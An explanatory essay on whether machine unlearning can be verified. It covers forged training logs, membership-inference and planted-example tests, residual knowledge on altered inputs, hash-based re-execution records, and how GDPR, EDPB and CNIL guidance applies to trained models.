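Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no one can prove from a model's weights that it has unlearned an example, because training with and without that example can produce the same weights.

The one-weight model from the re-execution example shows how. It starts at 0, trains on A and B (targets 1 and 5), then on C and D (targets 2 and 4), and ends at 1.08. Suppose someone asks the company to delete B. C and D would have produced the same gradient in the first update as A and B, because both pairs of targets add up to 6. So the company can write a log in which the model trained on C and D twice. Anyone who re-runs this log gets 1.08, even though the log doesn't include B and the company hasn't changed the model. Re-running the original training with B's slot empty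 gives 0.68.

Thudi and colleagues consider a checker who receives a log of the weights before and after each training step, along with the minibatch used. The checker repeats each step from the recorded starting weights and accepts the log if every result is close enough to the recorded one. A company with the real log only has to replace the minibatches that contained the deleted example with others that produce nearly the same weights, which Thudi and colleagues call forging.

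### How close does a forgery have to be?

Such exact matches are rare in large networks, so a forger has to settle for an approximate one. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, trained by plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01. For each step that had used the deleted image, they drew random minibatches without it and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With minibatches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights were typically about 10⁻⁶ from the recorded ones. When they drew from only a sixtieth of the images, the error was still below 10⁻⁴.

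An error of a millionth can be as large as the deleted image's own contribution. In a minibatch of 1,000 at that learning rate, an image whose gradient has length 1 moves the weights by 10⁻⁵. If the network already classifies the image well, its gradient might be a tenth as long and move them by 10⁻⁶. A checker who tolerates errors of that size may be unable to tell whether the image was in the minibatch, even if nobody searched for a good forgery.

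The experiment tested single steps, each starting from the recorded weights, so errors could not build up. Training on the substitute minibatches from the beginning could drift away from the original run. The search can also take more computation than retraining. One pass over 60,000 images takes 60 minibatches of 1,000, so this happens when the search tries more than 60 candidates for every forged step. A company might still run the search to keep a model it likes.

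Thudi and colleagues also prove that forgeries exist for any tolerance above zero, if the forger can choose the minibatch size and keep collecting data from the same source. As minibatches grow, their average gradients all approach the same value, so one minibatch can replace another. But with minibatches that large, no single example affects training much, so the theorem applies best when there is little influence to remove. Thudi and colleagues suggest that easily forged runs may leak less information about individual examples.

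### What follows for users and developers

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning shouldn't be defined by the closeness of the final weights, since a company could meet that definition by doing nothing. This is a good objection to a definition that requires only that some run without the example could reach those weights. But it doesn't refute the definition from Ginart and colleagues, which depends on how probable each result is. If the company normally shuffles its data and uses each example once, retraining without B could never use C and D twice. The company could adopt a stranger sampling rule that allows this, but that would be a different training algorithm. So a claim of removal has to specify the algorithm, as Thudi and colleagues recommend.

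Neither the weights nor a plausible log proves to a sceptical user that her data is gone. Even an honest developer who has retrained the model perfectly can't prove that she did so by handing over the weights.

It is easier to show that removal failed than that it worked. If a model reproduces a long private letter after the company claims to have removed it, and the training data contained no other copy, the removal clearly failed.

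### Testing how the model behaves

A common test is membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether an example was in the training data. The attacker might look for unusually high confidence in the right answer. A successful attack after unlearning suggests that the example still influences the model, but a failed attack may just have been too weak to detect the influence. Unlearning can also push the model's confidence on the example far below that of a model retrained without it. The model would then pass a test that looks only for high confidence, but the unusually low confidence could reveal that someone had asked for the example to be deleted.

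A model retrained without the example is the proper reference for comparison. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that the people whose data is at stake don't have the retrained model, and a company that had it could simply publish it. One retrained model is also only one draw from a distribution. To check a certificate with δ = 10⁻⁵ by experiment alone, an auditor could need well over 100,000 models, because the failures it allows may be as rare as one in 100,000. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on a retrained model "generally not auditable" and proposes testing the outputs for statistical independence instead.

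A third test is to train the model on the deleted examples and measure how quickly it relearns them. Unusually fast relearning suggests that some trace of them remained. But a model that has seen many similar examples will also learn these quickly, so the tester again needs a retrained model to know what speed is normal.

Planted examples avoid this problem. Before training, a user adds examples with a distinctive mark and a wrong label, so that a model trained on them gives the wrong label to any input with the mark. She later asks the company to delete them and checks whether the mark still triggers the wrong label. She doesn't need a retrained model for comparison, because only the planted examples link the mark to the wrong label.

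A user can get a clear answer from a few queries. Suppose a marked image gets the planted label 10% of the time by chance and 80% of the time if the company did nothing. If the user tries ten images, treats the results as independent and objects when at least five get the planted label, she will wrongly accuse an honest company about 0.16% of the time and miss a dishonest one about 0.64% of the time. But she has to plan this before training and add bad data. The test also covers only the planted examples, so a company that spotted them could remove them and keep everything else.

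Zhang and colleagues found that a dishonest company can pass both planted-example tests and re-runs of its log while keeping information from the deleted data. Setting the tolerance to zero doesn't prevent this. In one of their methods, the company does retrain using only retained data, but it chooses minibatches whose updates resemble those of the original run. The log is accurate, but the deleted data still influences the model through the choice of minibatches.

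### Slightly altered copies

A test on the deleted examples can also miss influence that appears on nearby inputs. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) tests classifiers on deleted photographs with changes too small for people to notice. Sometimes the unlearned classifier still recognised an altered photograph when a retrained one did not. Hsu and colleagues call this residual knowledge. On CIFAR-10, with changes of size about 0.03, they found it for over 7% of the deleted images.

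A single disagreement proves little, since two retrained models can also disagree about an altered image. It is more worrying if the unlearned model tends to recognise more of these images than a retrained one does. Hsu and colleagues reduced this tendency by training the model further, with a penalty for recognising altered copies of deleted images. They tested this only on image classifiers.

They also argue that disagreements on altered inputs are inevitable even for certified methods, but their theorem supports only a weaker claim. It assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, and with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the probability of disagreement it guarantees is at most about 0.003%. A certificate for the weights also limits what anyone can learn by testing altered images, because every such test is a calculation on those weights. The 7% figure is good evidence against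 relying on accuracy on the original images, but it doesn't show that certificates fail.

### Giving a language-model test a correct deletion

One way to assess an unlearning test is to apply it to a deletion already known to be correct. In the bit-for-bit re-executions reported in *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025), the Llama model failed TOFU's forget-quality test even after an exact deletion, probably because the published reference model came from a different training recipe. The test is based on a statistic, D, that measures the largest gap between two models' score distributions on the deleted questions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate).

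The Llama model's D from the published reference model was 0.2075 before the deletion and 0.2100 after the exact deletion, so by this measure a correct deletion was marginally worse than doing nothing. The D between the versions before and after deletion was only 0.015.

Abdullah X didn't test a matching model trained without the deleted authors, so these figures can't show how well exact deletion changes behaviour.

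The test's usual score is a p-value, which also depends on the number of questions. With 400 questions, a D of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, a clear failure. With 40 questions, the same D gives a p-value of about 0.4, which would normally count as a pass.

### Why output tests miss the optimiser state

A model's outputs depend on its weights, not its optimiser state. Two checkpoints with the same weights but different Adam averages would therefore get identical results on every test of outputs. In the straight-slope example, the engineer corrected the weight but not the momentum total, and the resulting model would still pass every such test.

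A relearning test could detect an average left over in the optimiser state, but only if the tester resumed training with that saved state instead of a new one. Otherwise an auditor needs access to the checkpoint, and either evidence of how the company produced it or a checkpoint trained without the example to compare it with.

### Records of the procedure

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one digit of the file almost certainly changes the hash, so matching hashes are strong evidence that two training states are identical. Hashes can't show that two states are close, because a tiny rounding difference gives a completely different hash. Comparing hashes therefore works best when training can be re-run deterministically.

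Abdullah X recorded hashes of the training plan, the log, the prepared data, the weights and the optimiser state. Before each re-run, a program built a new data store without the deleted rows and checked that it contained none of their identifiers. For Pythia 2.8B, the log and its list of example identifiers took up 4.1 megabytes, less than 0.04% of one checkpoint's size.

With these records, a third party can load the early checkpoint, repeat the steps using the reduced data store, and compare the final hashes. A match supports the claim that this starting point, plan and data lead to exactly these weights and this optimiser state.

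Fixing the plan in advance also prevents the minibatch selection that Zhang and colleagues describe. The re-run has to leave the deleted example's slot empty, so the company can't fill it with a similar example of its choosing. This works only if the company gave the plan's hash to someone else before the deletion request arrived. Otherwise, it could replace both the files and the record of their hashes.

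### Whom the verifier still has to trust

Even a perfect re-run leaves several things for the verifier to take on trust:

- The log describes the run that produced the original model, and the early checkpoint really is clean. An earlier training phase may have used the example.
- The list of deleted rows is complete. The same letter might appear elsewhere under another identifier.
- The company has deleted other copies. Abdullah X notes that a reduced data store doesn't establish erasure from backups, caches or old checkpoints.
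- Users receive the model that the auditor checked.

The auditor also needs the retained data, so everyone whose data remains has to trust the auditor with it. Even the list of identifiers can be a problem, because it still records that the deleted example existed, and an identifier based on a person's name would be personal data. Abdullah X suggests replacing such identifiers with protected pseudonyms.

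Zhang and colleagues describe two proposals that reduce the need to trust the company's computers. One runs unlearning inside a secure part of a processor, which shifts some of the trust to the chip's manufacturer. The other produces a cryptographic proof that the computation followed the rules. Neither proves by itself that the company declared all its data. Thudi and colleagues add that a company could first search for substitute examples, then produce a valid proof of training on them. They also expect checking to be too demanding for ordinary users, and suggest that a trusted regulator could do it for them.

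### What European law asks

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" in certain cases, such as when the data was processed unlawfully, or when the person withdraws consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression and some research. The article doesn't mention trained models.

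The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model's parameters may hold "absorbed" personal data, so regulators can't assume that every model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training data, or obtain it through queries, by means reasonably likely to be used.

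Anonymity is a different standard from matching a model trained without the deleted example. A model could be anonymous while its weights still reflect that example, and a model retrained without it could still reveal personal data about other people.

According to the Opinion, passing a test against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Regulators should also examine the developer's documentation, and if they can't confirm from it that the developer took effective measures, they may find that it has failed its duty of accountability. If a developer used data unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible and the order would be proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. They may consider whether retraining could remedy the violation.

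The CNIL, France's data protection regulator, gives more practical advice in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026). It says people's rights cover both the training data and any model that isn't anonymous, but the response can depend on how sensitive the data is and how much retraining would cost. The CNIL lists retraining and output filters as possible remedies, and calls current solutions either expensive and delicate or imperfect. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, a company may retrain periodically to handle requests in batches, and should use filters or similar measures where retraining would be disproportionate. Either remedy could satisfy a regulator, but a filter leaves the model's weights unchanged.

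The CNIL's guidance distinguishes between the training data, the model and the system built around the model, which may include a separate knowledge base. The Opinion doesn't mention checkpoints or optimiser state, but the EDPB does say that information can be personal data even when encoded in a form only a machine can read. So a saved checkpoint or optimiser state would presumably be covered if someone could extract personal data from it. A replay buffer that holds a person's records is a clearer case, because those records are stored personal data.

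The CNIL also says that a company unable to identify people in its training data doesn't have to keep that data just to retrain later. A company could therefore follow this guidance and lack the records needed to rerun the training exactly.
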